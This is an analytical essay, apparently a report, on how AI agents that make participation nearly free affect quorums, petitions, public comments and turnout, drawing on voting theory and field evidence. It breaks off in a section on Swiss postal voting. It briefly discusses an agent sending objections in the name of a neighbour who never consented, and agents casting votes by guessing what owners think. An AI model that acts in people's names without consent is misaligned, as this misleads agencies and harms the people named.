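# What collective decisions lose when AI agents make participation nearly free

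## What participation counts are used for, and what AI agents change

Governments, companies and clubs settle many questions by counting the people who take part, whether through ballots in an election, signatures on a petition or letters about a planned road. Taking part has always required some time, effort, money or attention, such as an evening reading up on the issue or a walk to the polling station. This is the participation cost. People with little at stake often decide that taking part isn't worth it, so the size of a count has been some indication of how much people care and how much they know. An AI agent, a system built on a language model that can carry out tasks such as drafting, submitting or voting, can take over much of the work, so the count may rise without anybody caring more than before.

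How much that matters depends on what the count is for.

### Deciding, triggering and informing

In under two years, Slovenia used one count to advise parliament on assisted dying, another to trigger a referendum, and a third to decide whether the law would stand. According to Euronews' *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law for terminally ill patients in referendum* (2025), voters backed the idea in a nonbinding referendum in 2024, and parliament passed a law in July 2025. Opponents then collected more than 40,000 signatures to force another vote, and in November 2025 about 53 percent of voters rejected the law.

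Elections, binding referendums and shareholder votes are all deciding counts. So are votes in a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a body whose members vote with blockchain tokens and where software carries out their decisions. In these counts, agents acting honestly for eligible voters can raise turnout, the share of the electorate that takes part, to at most 100 percent.

The ceiling protects a triggering count much less, because the threshold is usually far below it. According to UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, the government responds to petitions that get 10,000 signatures on the British petitions site, and Parliament considers those that reach 100,000 for debate and almost always debates them. Each person may sign a petition only once. But 100,000 is well under one percent of the population, so if signing became somewhat easier, many more petitions could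 reach that threshold, and they would all compete for the same debating time.

Comments, consultations and letters only inform decisions. In the United States, federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and invite comments on them. Agencies have to consider the relevant material in the comments, and courts expect them to answer any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The number of comments has no legal force. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells commenters on its website that "the comment process is not a vote." Yet the Conference wants any total that an agency reports to include identical comments, and it declined to say what weight, if any, the total should have.

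### Three quorum rules

Many counts that decide an outcome require a quorum as well as a majority. In *What are the best quorum rules?*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) list the usual reasons: low turnout can make a result look illegitimate, an energetic minority may defeat what most of the electorate wants, and some changes should require broad agreement.

A **participation quorum** is a rule that a vote counts only if a set share of eligible people take part. Suppose four of the nine must vote. If two vote in favour and one against, the proposal fails because turnout is too low. If a fourth person votes yes, it passes by three to one. If the fourth votes no instead, the quorum is met and the vote is tied at two all. If chance decides ties, that opponent has turned a certain win into an even chance of losing. Opponents may therefore choose strategic abstention, which means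 not voting because that serves their aim better than voting. *Italy*, a news report for the broadcaster DW (Shelton, 2025), describes five referendums on labour and citizenship law that needed a turnout of 50 percent plus one and got about 30 percent. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who opposed them, had gone to a polling station to announce that she would not vote.

An **approval quorum** is a rule that a proposal passes only if it wins a majority and the yes votes reach a set share of all eligible people. If the quorum is three of nine eligible people, a proposal with one vote against it fails with two yes votes and passes with three. In August 2025, Taiwan voted on whether a nuclear plant should keep operating. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported 4.34 million votes in favour and 1.51 million against. The proposal still failed because the yes votes came to 21.7 percent of eligible voters, about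 660,000 votes short of the 25 percent the law required. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* attributed this to low turnout, which is a little imprecise, because another million no votes would have raised turnout without changing the result.

Under a **rejection quorum**, voters strike down a law only if the no votes are a majority and also reach a set share of all eligible people. If that share is three of nine, two votes against and one in favour leave the law standing, but a third vote against strikes it down. Slovenia requires 20 percent of the electorate. In one referendum there, turnout was near 41 percent and 53 percent of votes were against, so the no side reached roughly 22 percent of the electorate and the law was struck down. With the same split at 37 percent turnout, the law would have stood.

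The labels are unreliable, so anyone auditing a system should read the text of its rule. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues use "rejection quorum" for a harsher rule, under which opponents who reach the threshold win even when they are in the minority. In their nine-person electorate, four opponents can block a change that the other five support. International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*, part of the intergovernmental organisation's elections database, lists a Danish rule of the Slovenian type, with a 30 percent threshold, under "approval quorum".

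Whether to have a quorum at all is disputed. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends against quorums in principle in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, and accepts approval quorums only for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. One of its concerns is that a threshold tempts people to falsify turnout.

### What it costs to take part

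In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs described the burden of voting as mainly the time it takes to register, find out which parties are running, deliberate, get to the polls and mark the ballot. Apart from registration, these steps fall into three parts: learning about the issue, forming a view and acting on it.

Blais, Daoust and colleagues (2019), in *What is the cost of voting?*, measured how difficult people found voting, treating learning and deciding as one task. They surveyed around 2,000 people in each of two Canadian provinces during the 2008 federal election and asked how hard it was to get to the polling station and how hard it was to make up their minds. On a scale from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult), the trip averaged 0.14 and the decision 0.33, but the difficulty of the trip was more closely related to whether people voted. With other influences held constant, the chance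 that someone was certain to vote fell from 69 percent among those who found the trip easiest to 48 percent among those who found it hardest. Across the same range of difficulty in deciding, it fell only from 68 to 63 percent.

If that pattern holds elsewhere, an agent that casts the vote would raise turnout more than one that explains the ballot. But it may well not hold everywhere, since most Canadians know something about their federal parties before a campaign begins. The effort of deciding how to vote mattered more in the provincial elections a few months later, with the same chance falling from 70 to 54 percent. It probably matters even more for a ballot on an obscure zoning rule or a change to a DAO's software.

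Submitting a comment or formal objection takes more work than marking a ballot. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) takes a scheme that public administration researchers use to classify the costs of dealing with the state, and matches each cost to an AI capability that could reduce it. Learning costs fall when a model summarises regulations in plain language. Compliance costs, the work of getting through a procedure, fall when an agent writes the text, fills in the forms, navigates the website and keeps track of deadlines. Psychological costs fall when it handles the rejections and follow-up calls. The scheme doesn't include the work of forming a view, presumably because a person claiming a benefit already knows what she wants. But someone the council consults about a transport plan may not have an opinion yet.

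### Four kinds of AI help

Suppose a resident dislikes a proposed bypass and asks a chatbot for an objection in proper planning language. She no longer has to write the letter herself, but she still has to hear about the bypass, decide she is against it and send the letter. The letter may give reasons she never thought of, and officials who take a well-argued letter as a sign of a well-informed writer will overestimate how much she knows.

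An agent that submits the text takes over the last step a person still had to do. Bulk submission doesn't require a language model. Regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, has an interface that lets other software submit comments in large numbers.

Voting on a standing instruction goes further, because the voter need not know that a particular vote is taking place. A shareholder with a general view on executive pay might tell an agent once to oppose every package above a certain size, and the agent would then apply that rule at each company's meeting.

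In the last step, the agent also guesses the person's view. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, describes a hypothetical agent that has its owner's voting history and past conversations, and consults her only when it cannot confidently predict her view. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether agents can infer a person's preferences on proposals that person has not evaluated. A vote cast this way counts someone who may never have heard of the question.

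| Kind of help | Removes learning about the issue? | Removes forming a view? | Removes carrying out the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a text | Partly | No, though it may supply the reasons | The writing only |
| Submitting it | No | No | Yes |
| Voting on a standing instruction | Yes, for each new ballot | After the first time | Yes |
| Guessing the view as well | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom two rows overlap. For example, "Vote for whatever is best for the environment" is a standing instruction, but an agent would have to guess a lot to follow it.

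### Acting for someone, and using someone's name

All of this assumes that the person wants the help, but the same agent could send the same objection to the bypass in the name of a neighbour who knows nothing about it. The Administrative Conference distinguishes three kinds of comments. Mass comments arrive in large volumes from members of the public, often with identical wording. Computer-generated comments are written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them. Only false attribution depends on whether the named person consented, so a computer-generated comment can be honest. People can also forge comments without software.

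Falsely attributing a comment to someone harms that person, may be a crime, and can deceive an agency when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge. The Conference recommends that agencies let people ask to have such comments removed or anonymized, even after the deadline.

Consent also comes in degrees, which there was less reason to consider when a set of categories was written in 2021. Someone may approve the exact wording of a comment, tell an agent to oppose new roads wherever they come up, or merely leave an assistant logged in to her accounts. All three would pass an identity check because the name is real. Confirming that she agreed to the entry takes a separate check, and neither check measures how much time or effort she put into it.

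### What is in use and what is a proposal

People already widely use AI to draft submissions. Schmitz and colleagues gathered 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in submissions to AI. In 87 percent of them, AI provided easily produced, legally polished text, and people generally handled the rest of the procedure themselves. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges. They write that agents navigating government websites on their own were "not yet evident", but they note that a short online form completed by an agent can look exactly like one completed by a person, so some agent use may have gone unnoticed.

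AI delegates, meaning agents authorised to choose and cast a particular person's vote, remain a proposal for public elections. The AI Frontiers excerpt is favourable to the idea but introduces it with the words "far more speculatively". In a research setting, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that interviewed people and then argued on their behalf over how to divide a budget for AI safety. The 746 participants preferred this to giving their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves.

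### People kept out, and information let in

There is a strong case for welcoming agents that make participation easier, because its burdens fall hardest on people with the least to spare. Schmitz and colleagues note that friction in public services puts off poorer and less digitally skilled users more than others, and the AI Frontiers excerpt makes the same point about direct democracy, where less affluent groups tend to vote less. Equal access to a good agent could narrow that gap, but *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that agents could either strengthen grassroots groups or amplify the influence of elites, depending on who has them.

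The case for worry also starts from the time that participation takes. If supporting a petition to save a library takes an hour and 300 people do it, the council learns that 300 people valued the library at more than an hour of their time. If an agent can then do it at a tap and 3,000 people sign, the extra 2,700 might be carers and shift workers who love the library but never had a free hour, or people with a mild liking for libraries in general. The council can't tell from the total how many are in each group. The old total was hard to interpret too, because a retired person can spare an hour more easily than someone with two jobs, so it partly measured spare time.

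In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will erode deliberation and weaken civil society by making it cheaper and more common for citizens to propose laws themselves. Signature thresholds are also exposed. Schmitz and colleagues observe that the services in their more serious cases had been resilient because using them took effort, not because of their design, and the same is probably true of many of these thresholds. The exposure varies a great deal, though. Signing an online petition was already quick before AI agents, while writing a detailed objection to a planning document could take days.

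In a vote on how to spend a local budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people voted, about 12 percent. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports these figures and examines what happens if AI represents those who stayed away. The other 12,607 may still have cared about the outcome, but if agents voted for all of them, guesses about their preferences would outnumber the ballots people cast by more than seven to one.

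## Reading turnout as a measure of how strongly people feel

The 12 percent who voted in Aarau probably cared more about the town's budget than the 88 percent who didn't. If so, that was a reason to let them decide. A majority vote in which everyone takes part doesn't measure preference intensity, which is how much a person gains or loses from the outcome. If 51 people slightly prefer a car park and 49 would hate to lose the playground it would replace, the car park wins. If voting takes up an evening, many of the 51 may not bother, and the playground may survive.

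Krishna and Morgan (2012) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*. They judge a vote by the utilitarian standard, which favours the outcome with the largest total benefit after adding up everyone's gains and losses. Majority rule often fails that standard when everyone votes. They show that when voting takes effort and people may stay at home, majority rule meets the standard almost every time in a large electorate, under certain conditions. If those conditions hold in practice, agents that make voting effortless would remove this advantage.

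### Who votes when it takes effort

Suppose a group must choose between A and B by majority, with a coin toss if the votes are equal. A vote helps a person's side only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result by making or breaking a tie. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a person votes if

*cost of voting < intensity × chance of being pivotal*

with cost and intensity on the same scale. Making or breaking a tie improves a side's odds of winning by a half. The "chance" in the formula is therefore half the probability that the other votes are tied, plus half the probability that the person's own side is one vote behind.

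The simplest case has uniform costs: every cost between zero and some maximum is equally common, whichever side people are on and however much they care. The share of people with a cost below some cut-off is then proportional to the cut-off. Someone who cares three times as much as her neighbour has a cut-off three times as high, so she is three times as likely to vote. Adding up the supporters on each side gives

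*votes for A ÷ votes for B = (total stake of A ÷ total stake of B) × (pivot chance for A ÷ pivot chance for B)*

where a side's total stake is its share of the electorate times the average intensity of its supporters.

The votes would match the stakes exactly if an extra vote were equally likely to change the result for either side, but these chances differ whenever one side is ahead. An extra vote for B matters if the other votes are tied or B is one vote behind, and B is more likely to be one behind if it is expected to lose. Supporters of the trailing side therefore have more reason to vote, which narrows the gap.

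This extra motivation can't reverse the gap, though, because it lasts only while a side is behind. Suppose A has the larger total stake but B gets more votes. A's supporters, being on the trailing side, would then have the higher pivot chance. Both fractions on the right of the equation would be above one, so A would get more votes than B, which contradicts the assumption.

### Two thirds against one third

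In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, about 100 people are eligible to vote. Two thirds favour A with an intensity of 1/3, one third favour B with an intensity of 1, and voting costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/3. Solving the equations for both sides together gives the last two rows of this table.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the electorate | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Intensity | 1/3 | 1 |
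| Total stake | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| Votes if voting is free | 67 | 33 |
| Share who vote if it takes effort | 10% | 25% |
| Expected votes if it takes effort | 6.4 | 8.4 |

A wins by two to one when voting is free, but costly voting favours B, whose supporters have more at stake in total. B's side has one and a half times as much at stake as A's but gets only about a third more votes, so anyone who reads the margin as a measure of the stakes will underestimate the difference. The underestimate is worse when nobody knows how many people are on each side. In another of Krishna and Morgan's examples, which has this uncertainty, B's supporters care four times as much, but B gets only about twice as many votes.

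With so few voters, luck matters a lot, and B wins only about 70 percent of the time. Its chance of winning rises to more than 99 percent with a million eligible people. This illustrates the theorem that the side with the larger total stake becomes almost certain to win as the electorate grows.

The theorem holds even if voting costs aren't uniformly distributed. In a large electorate, the chance of being pivotal is so small that only people with costs close to zero vote, and almost any smooth distribution of costs is roughly uniform over a narrow enough range near zero. The argument does require that some people have costs very close to zero, that practically nobody has a cost of exactly zero, and that costs are unrelated to which side people are on or how much they care.

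The published version of the theorem, in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015), allows for much more uncertainty about the size of the electorate. It sets conditions on how intensities, costs and electorate sizes vary, under which the side with the larger total stake wins with a probability that approaches one. The paper also shows that the side with the smaller stake can win when those conditions fail.

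AI agents are most likely to break the condition on the effort of voting, but making voting easier doesn't necessarily break it. Suppose an agent halves the effort for everyone in the group of 100. Expected turnout rises from about 15 votes to about 23, and B stays ahead by the same proportion, because people who care more are still more likely to vote. If the agent reduces the effort to zero, everyone votes and A wins. Turnout reflects how strongly people feel only when some of them still find voting not worth the trouble.

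Free voting has a less obvious effect on supermajority rules. Suppose A needs two thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, a vote for B counts twice as much as a vote for A. When voting takes effort, Krishna and Morgan find that the stakes of B's supporters count four times as much as those of A's, because B's supporters also have more reason to turn out. For example, if the others have cast three votes for A and one for B, one more vote for B turns defeat straight into victory, which no single vote for A can do. So if everybody cares equally, A needs the support of 80 percent of a large electorate when voting takes effort, but only 67 percent when it is free. Making voting free could therefore weaken the protection a two-thirds rule gives a minority, even if the rule stays the same.

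### What if the majority should win?

Not everyone would call B the right winner in that example. In *No Midcost Democracy*, Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025) look for the voting cost at which the majority is most likely to get its way. In their model, everyone has the same amount at stake and faces the same cost. Some people vote whatever the cost, and the rest vote only if their vote might change the result.

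They find that the majority's choice wins when voting takes a lot of effort and when it takes almost none, but that it may not win in between. Suppose that 60 percent of 10,000 people prefer A, 10 percent always vote, and winning is worth 100 hours of free time to each person. If voting takes many hours, only the people who always vote turn up, and A wins by about 600 to 400. If it takes no time, everyone votes and A wins by 6,000 to 4,000.

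If voting takes 45 minutes, the formulas in *No Midcost Democracy* allow an outcome in which each side expects about 1,400 votes, with 28 percent of B's occasional voters turning out against 15 percent of A's. Nobody has a reason to change their decision about voting, because in a race that close a vote is worth exactly 45 minutes to either side. The majority loses its advantage, and each side is equally likely to win. In this example, such an outcome is possible when voting takes between about 27 and 69 minutes. Both limits are inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the electorate, so for a million people the range would be roughly 3 to 7 minutes.

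The coin toss is only one possible outcome, because at the same costs there are also stable outcomes in which A wins. It also depends on everyone facing the same cost. Gersbach and colleagues expect similar results if costs vary, but Krishna and Morgan's reasoning suggests that the larger side would then keep at least a small lead. If the race were exactly even, a vote for either side would be equally likely to change the result, so the same share of each side would vote and the larger side would be ahead after all.

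Taken at face value, the result means partial automation could be worse for the majority than either no automation or a lot of it. An agent that cuts a two-hour task to 45 minutes would move the example into the risky range, and one that cuts the task to five minutes would move the example back out.

The two papers judge free voting by different standards, so their conclusions don't contradict each other. When everyone has the same amount at stake, the majority's choice also has the largest total benefit, so the standards agree. They can give different answers when the minority cares more. In the two-thirds example, free voting succeeds if the goal is to give each person an equal say, but fails if the goal is the largest total benefit. No experiment can settle which standard is right. Krishna and Morgan's theorem implies that 10 percent of the electorate will defeat the other 90 percent if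 they care more than nine times as much, which some people will see as an argument against the utilitarian standard. A designer who wants intensity to count could measure it directly instead of relying on turnout, for example by giving people a budget of votes to spread across several issues.

Whichever standard one prefers, the effort of voting is a loss. *Generalized majority rules* (Faravelli and Man, 2020) shows that if people already know which side is larger and the population is big enough, every voting rule does worse than giving the larger side its choice without a vote. Presumably this is because the vote would almost certainly give the same answer, after people had spent their time on it.

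### The chance of being pivotal is tiny

Krishna and Morgan's theorem assumes that people vote because they might change the result. In a national election they almost certainly won't. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) collects estimates of the odds. In the 2008 US presidential election, the chance that one vote would decide the outcome was about 1 in 60 million, and in several states it was below 1 in a billion. For a seat in the House of Representatives it was roughly 1 in 89,000, and for a seat in a state legislature 1 in 15,000. At 1 in 60 million, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a trip to the polls would have to value the result at $600 million for the chance of deciding it to justify going.

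The theory therefore predicts hardly any turnout. With a million people and the same preferences and costs as in the two-thirds example, it predicts about 460 votes. Real turnout is far higher, so most people must have other reasons to vote. They may feel a duty, enjoy expressing their opinion, or want their neighbours to see them at the polling station.

Even a few such voters are enough to make the theorem fail. Suppose that one percent of each side in that electorate of a million votes out of duty, casting 6,667 votes for A and 3,333 for B. Nobody else has a realistic chance of changing the result, so the rest stay home and A wins. The result is the same if that one percent votes because agents do it for them with no effort on their part. A small group of people with agents could therefore make the outcome depend on how many people support each side rather than how strongly they feel,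 long before most people have an agent.

But if people vote mostly out of duty, turnout may already reveal little about how strongly they feel. Kaplow and Kominers study elections in which people vote whenever the satisfaction of voting outweighs the burden. If neither is related to people's preferences, those who vote are a representative sample of the electorate, and the result is the same as with full turnout, however low turnout is. Removing the burden would then change only the number of votes. If either does vary with preferences, those who vote can differ from the electorate in any direction. So a rise in turnout after an organisation introduces agents doesn't show that its votes have become more representative.

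Turnout can also reflect how strongly people feel when they vote out of duty or to express themselves. If people who care more also feel a stronger duty to vote, turnout again gives their preferences more weight. But Kaplow and Kominers point out that the opposite could happen. If people get more satisfaction from voting for a candidate close to their own views, those with extreme and possibly intense preferences will stay home when both candidates are moderate.

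An agent may reduce the satisfaction of voting as well as the effort. Kaplow and Kominers discuss a study by Patricia Funk, which found that voting by mail reduced both, since a person who posts a ballot saves a trip but loses the chance to be seen voting. An agent might have a similar but stronger effect, because people may not feel they have done their duty if software did it for them.

*Altruism and Voting* offers another explanation of high turnout, also based on the chance of casting the deciding vote. If people are unsure how others will vote, that chance falls roughly in proportion to the size of the electorate, but the number of people who stand to benefit from the right result grows in the same proportion. Someone who cares even a little about everybody else may therefore have as much reason to vote in a national election as in a village one. On this account, turnout still reflects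 how strongly people feel, but about what they believe is at stake for everyone, which may have little to do with what they stand to gain themselves.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to vote when their vote is more likely to decide the outcome. In a 2007 laboratory study, Levine and Palfrey found that people abstained more when one side had a large lead and when the electorate was bigger. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) describes this as strong experimental evidence. Outside the laboratory, close elections attract somewhat more voters, but Kaplow and Kominers suggest that this may be because close elections also attract more publicity and campaigning. They cite field experiments in which people's beliefs about how close a race was had essentially no effect on whether they voted.

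These findings are consistent if group size matters. In the group of 100, a supporter of A had nearly a 1 in 10 chance of being pivotal, which is high enough to consider when deciding whether to vote. Turnout is probably better evidence of intensity in a residents' association or a small DAO than in a national election, and such groups would lose more if their members handed voting over to agents.

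### Some people find it harder to vote

Even in a small group, turnout reflects intensity only if both sides find voting about equally hard. When voting is harder for one side, that side's turnout falls just as it would if its supporters cared less. In the two-thirds example, B's total stake is one and a half times A's. If voting typically takes B's supporters more than one and a half times as much effort, because they work longer hours or live further from the polling station, A gets more votes.

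In *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, Meir (2025) considers this a serious and neglected problem. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A, but many of them are less informed or find it harder to vote. If 30 percent of A's supporters and 50 percent of B's turn out, B wins by 20 votes to 18 for every 100 people. Meir lists typical turnout of 52 to 62 percent in US presidential elections and 30 to 80 percent in Swiss referendums, but only 1 to 14 percent in votes on local budgets. Aarau's 12 percent was fairly high for a vote of its kind. In budget votes, some age, racial and income groups also take part at much higher rates than others.

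It is less clear how often this changes a result. Meir cites an estimate that more than 3 percent of US company board decisions would have gone the other way if every member had voted, and boards have high turnout by the standards of this list. But Meir also cites research on Swiss referendums which concluded that higher turnout probably wouldn't have changed the outcomes, although the public would have seen them as more legitimate. A large lead also makes a changed result less likely. With a 60 to 40 split, A still wins if 8 percent of people abstain, even if all of them support A.

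Meir describes the same event as Krishna and Morgan, in which a minority wins because the majority stayed at home. Whether that is a tyranny or a success depends partly on whether the majority didn't care or didn't have time to vote, and as with the library petition, we can't tell which from the totals.

Someone auditing a past vote can try to separate the two with a survey of voters and non-voters that asks which side they were on and how hard it was to take part, as the Canadian researchers did. If people weigh costs against intensity in the way the model assumes, then

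*relative intensity ≈ relative turnout rate × relative cost*

Suppose 25 percent of B's supporters and 10 percent of A's supporters voted. If both sides found voting equally hard, B's supporters cared roughly two and a half times as much as A's. If B's supporters found voting half as hard as A's did, they cared perhaps a quarter more. These estimates are rough at best. They leave out the trailing side's extra motivation to vote, and they are of little use if most people voted out of duty.

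The same formula shows when an agent would make turnout a better measure of intensity. In the two-thirds example, if voting is twice as burdensome for B's supporters as for A's, A wins without an agent even though B has more at stake. B would win if an agent helped its supporters with registration and travel until the burden was equal for both sides. But if only A's supporters can afford the agent, A's lead grows, and if the agent does all the work of voting for everyone, A wins by two to one.

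## Reading abstention as a sign of who is informed

In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for a governor, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution, although it came first on the ballot. The other million were already at the polls, so the effort of getting there can't explain why they skipped the amendment. Some of them probably didn't care about it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, offer another explanation: people who care but know little may get a better result by leaving the decision to those who know more. If so, abstention helps leave decisions to informed people, and agents that vote for everyone would undo this.

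### Three voters, one of whom knows the answer

Suppose the three trustees of a village hall are choosing between two roofers by majority vote, with a coin toss to break a tie. All three want a roof that won't leak. One trustee knows which roofer is better, and the other two have no idea.

If the two abstain, the group always chooses the better roofer. If each of them votes by flipping a fair coin, the group is right only 75 percent of the time, because a quarter of the time both vote for the wrong roofer. The result is just as bad if only one of them votes, because half the time her vote creates a tie, and half of those ties go the wrong way.

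Abstaining is better here even though voting takes no effort. When one uninformed trustee abstains, the other uninformed trustee can change the result only by cancelling the vote of the trustee who knows the answer, so her vote matters only when it is wrong. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the **swing voter's curse**, after the "winner's curse" in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease, the highest bidder has probably overestimated its uncertain value, and a sensible bidder allows for that in advance.

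The problem remains even when uninformed voters have a strong hunch. Suppose everyone knows that the cheaper roofer is the better one nine times out of ten. If both uninformed trustees vote for him, they outvote their informed colleague whenever she knows he is the wrong choice. The group is then right 90 percent of the time, when it could have been right every time. An agent that votes for whichever option its owner thinks is more likely to be right would make this mistake routinely.

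Sometimes an uninformed person should vote. If one trustee is married to the cheaper roofer and will vote for him regardless, the uninformed trustee should vote for the other roofer. The two votes cancel out, so the informed trustee decides. The uninformed trustee's vote is therefore not evidence of what she thinks about the roofers.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate how this could work in a large election. Suppose 36 percent of voters always support one candidate, 28 percent always support the other, and 36 percent want whichever is better, but only a tenth of this last group know which one that is. The theory predicts that some of the uninformed, about 8 percent of the electorate, will vote for the candidate with fewer loyal supporters to cancel the other's advantage, and that the rest, about 24 percent, will abstain. The informed voters, fewer than 4 percent of the electorate, then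 decide the result. If agents voted on behalf of the 24 percent, all following the same hunch, their votes would outnumber the informed ones by more than six to one.

### When everyone knows a little

Real experts make mistakes, which gives other people more reason to vote. Suppose the expert trustee is right only 90 percent of the time. If the other two are each right 80 percent of the time, and all three make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 93 percent of the time, more often than the expert alone. If the other two are each right only 70 percent of the time, the vote is right about 87 percent of the time. The vote and the expert are equally accurate when the other two are each right 75 percent of the time.

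McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, works out where this line falls in a large electorate whose members range from knowing nothing to being certain. When most votes are for the better option, it is more often one vote ahead than one vote behind, so a mistaken vote is more likely to change the result than a correct one. People should therefore vote only if they are confident enough to make up for this:

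*odds of being right > √(correct votes ÷ mistaken votes)*

If people's chances of being right are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, the line between abstaining and voting is at about 71 percent. Those above it are right 85 percent of the time on average, so correct votes outnumber mistaken ones by nearly six to one. The square root of that ratio is about 2.4, and odds of 2.4 to 1 are a 71 percent chance.

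In that example, 59 percent of people vote. Turnout is 52 percent if expertise is rarer, and 56 percent if nobody has more than a 51 percent chance of being right. These figures are realistic for a public election, and McMurray gets them without assuming that voting takes time or effort, or that people feel a duty to vote. The margins of victory are less realistic. The better option wins by 70 points in the first example and 52 in the second, and the race is close only in the third, where nobody knows much. Close elections are common, so either voters know very little about which option is better or, more plausibly, they also want different things.

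Under McMurray's assumptions, the group does best when people below the line abstain. If eleven people with evenly spread expertise all vote, the majority is wrong about 3.4 percent of the time. If those who are less than 71 percent sure abstain, that falls to about 2.2 percent. A vote shows which option someone prefers, and the decision to vote shows that she is fairly sure of it. When everyone votes, the count loses that second piece of information. Discouraging the moderately informed from voting would also make the result worse, because many fairly good judgements can outperform a few excellent ones.

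Turnout is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a decision. If the best-informed members of a DAO learn more, others have more reason to defer to them, so turnout can fall while decisions improve. If people just below the 71 percent accuracy line learn enough to cross it, turnout rises and decisions improve. An AI briefing could have that effect, but one that raises someone's accuracy from 55 to 65 percent leaves her below the line, and if it makes her feel 80 percent sure, she will vote when she should have abstained.

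### Voluntary and compulsory voting

An agent that votes whenever it can has much the same effect on turnout as compulsory voting. In *Voluntary voting*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) compare voluntary and compulsory voting among people who want the same outcome but have different information. They find that voluntary voting is better, even when voting is free.

Their reason differs from McMurray's because everyone in their model is equally skilled, but the evidence is lopsided. In an example from the working paper *Voluntary Voting* (Krishna and Morgan, 2008), two candidates are equally likely to be the better one. When A is better, 75 percent of people see evidence for A, but when B is better, only 60 percent see evidence for B.

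Suppose everyone has to vote and follows their own evidence. The vote will split about 60 to 40 if B is better and 75 to 25 if A is better, so a close race suggests that B is better. Someone with evidence for A should therefore reason that if her vote decides the election, B is probably the better candidate, and she should vote for B. Votes then no longer show what people know. When people are free to abstain, those with evidence for B vote at a higher rate. Their evidence is also stronger, making them 71 percent sure, compared with 65 percent for those with evidence for A. The difference in turnout makes up for the lopsided evidence, so everyone who votes can follow their own evidence.

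If voting takes effort, the share of people who vote shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, but the number who vote keeps rising, and the better candidate becomes almost certain to win. On this account, a low turnout can be enough to elect the better candidate, and a rule that pushes everyone to vote wastes people's time.

This reasoning assumes that people want roughly the same thing. The trustees agree about leaks, but they may disagree about whether to sell the hall. In that case, an uninformed trustee has less reason to trust an informed one. McMurray finds that some people still defer as long as interests overlap a little. Kim and Fey (2005) show that when interests are directly opposed, an election can leave up to two thirds of the electorate dissatisfied. Abstention is probably better evidence of deference when a DAO chooses a security auditor than when it divides money among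 its members.

### Do people really defer?

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) reports the first laboratory test of the theory. Groups voted on a question with a right answer, and some members had better information than others. The experimenters varied the share of partisans, who always favour one side, and the odds that each option was right. Uninformed voters behaved as if they understood the curse. They often abstained, and when there were partisans, they voted to offset the partisans' votes, though slightly less than the theory predicts. Overall turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions were close to the predictions.

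*Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), by the same team, reports similar results in groups three times as large. In one condition there were no partisans and the odds were five to four, so uninformed voters should have abstained. About 20 percent of them in the small groups and 10 percent in the large ones cast a vote that the theory counts as a mistake. In the other conditions, such mistakes were slightly more common in the large groups. When partisans were unevenly balanced, the quality of decisions also fell further than the theory predicts.

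These experiments show that people can defer when they know they are poorly informed. Outside the laboratory, people often don't realize that they are. McMurray also cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which people failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting.

Field evidence also links information to voting, but it is harder to interpret. Before a referendum on local government in Copenhagen, some randomly chosen districts tried out the policy, and McMurray reports that turnout was higher there. He also cites research showing that people who complete the whole ballot know more on average than those who skip items. Both findings fit deference, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people who are unsure which side they prefer expect less benefit from voting and don't bother.

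### What happened when voting became easier

Between 1978 and 2005, the Swiss cantons introduced postal voting one after another. Citizens automatically received their ballot papers by post and could mail them back instead of going to a polling station. Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer (2015), in *The Effects of Voting Costs on the Democratic Process and Public Finances*, compared cantons before and after the change, using federal votes from 1980 to 2010. They estimate that postal voting raised turnout by about 5 percentage points, from an average of around 44 percent. This result holds up well under different statistical assumptions.

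The evidence on who the new voters were is weaker. The education gap between voters and the general population narrowed by 0.07 years. Hodler and colleagues calculate that this would mean the new voters had about 0.6 years less schooling than existing voters. With the most flexible allowance for trends within each canton, the estimate falls by two thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Voters' knowledge also appeared to fall by 0.02 to 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but under the more cautious of two statistical tests this could be chance.

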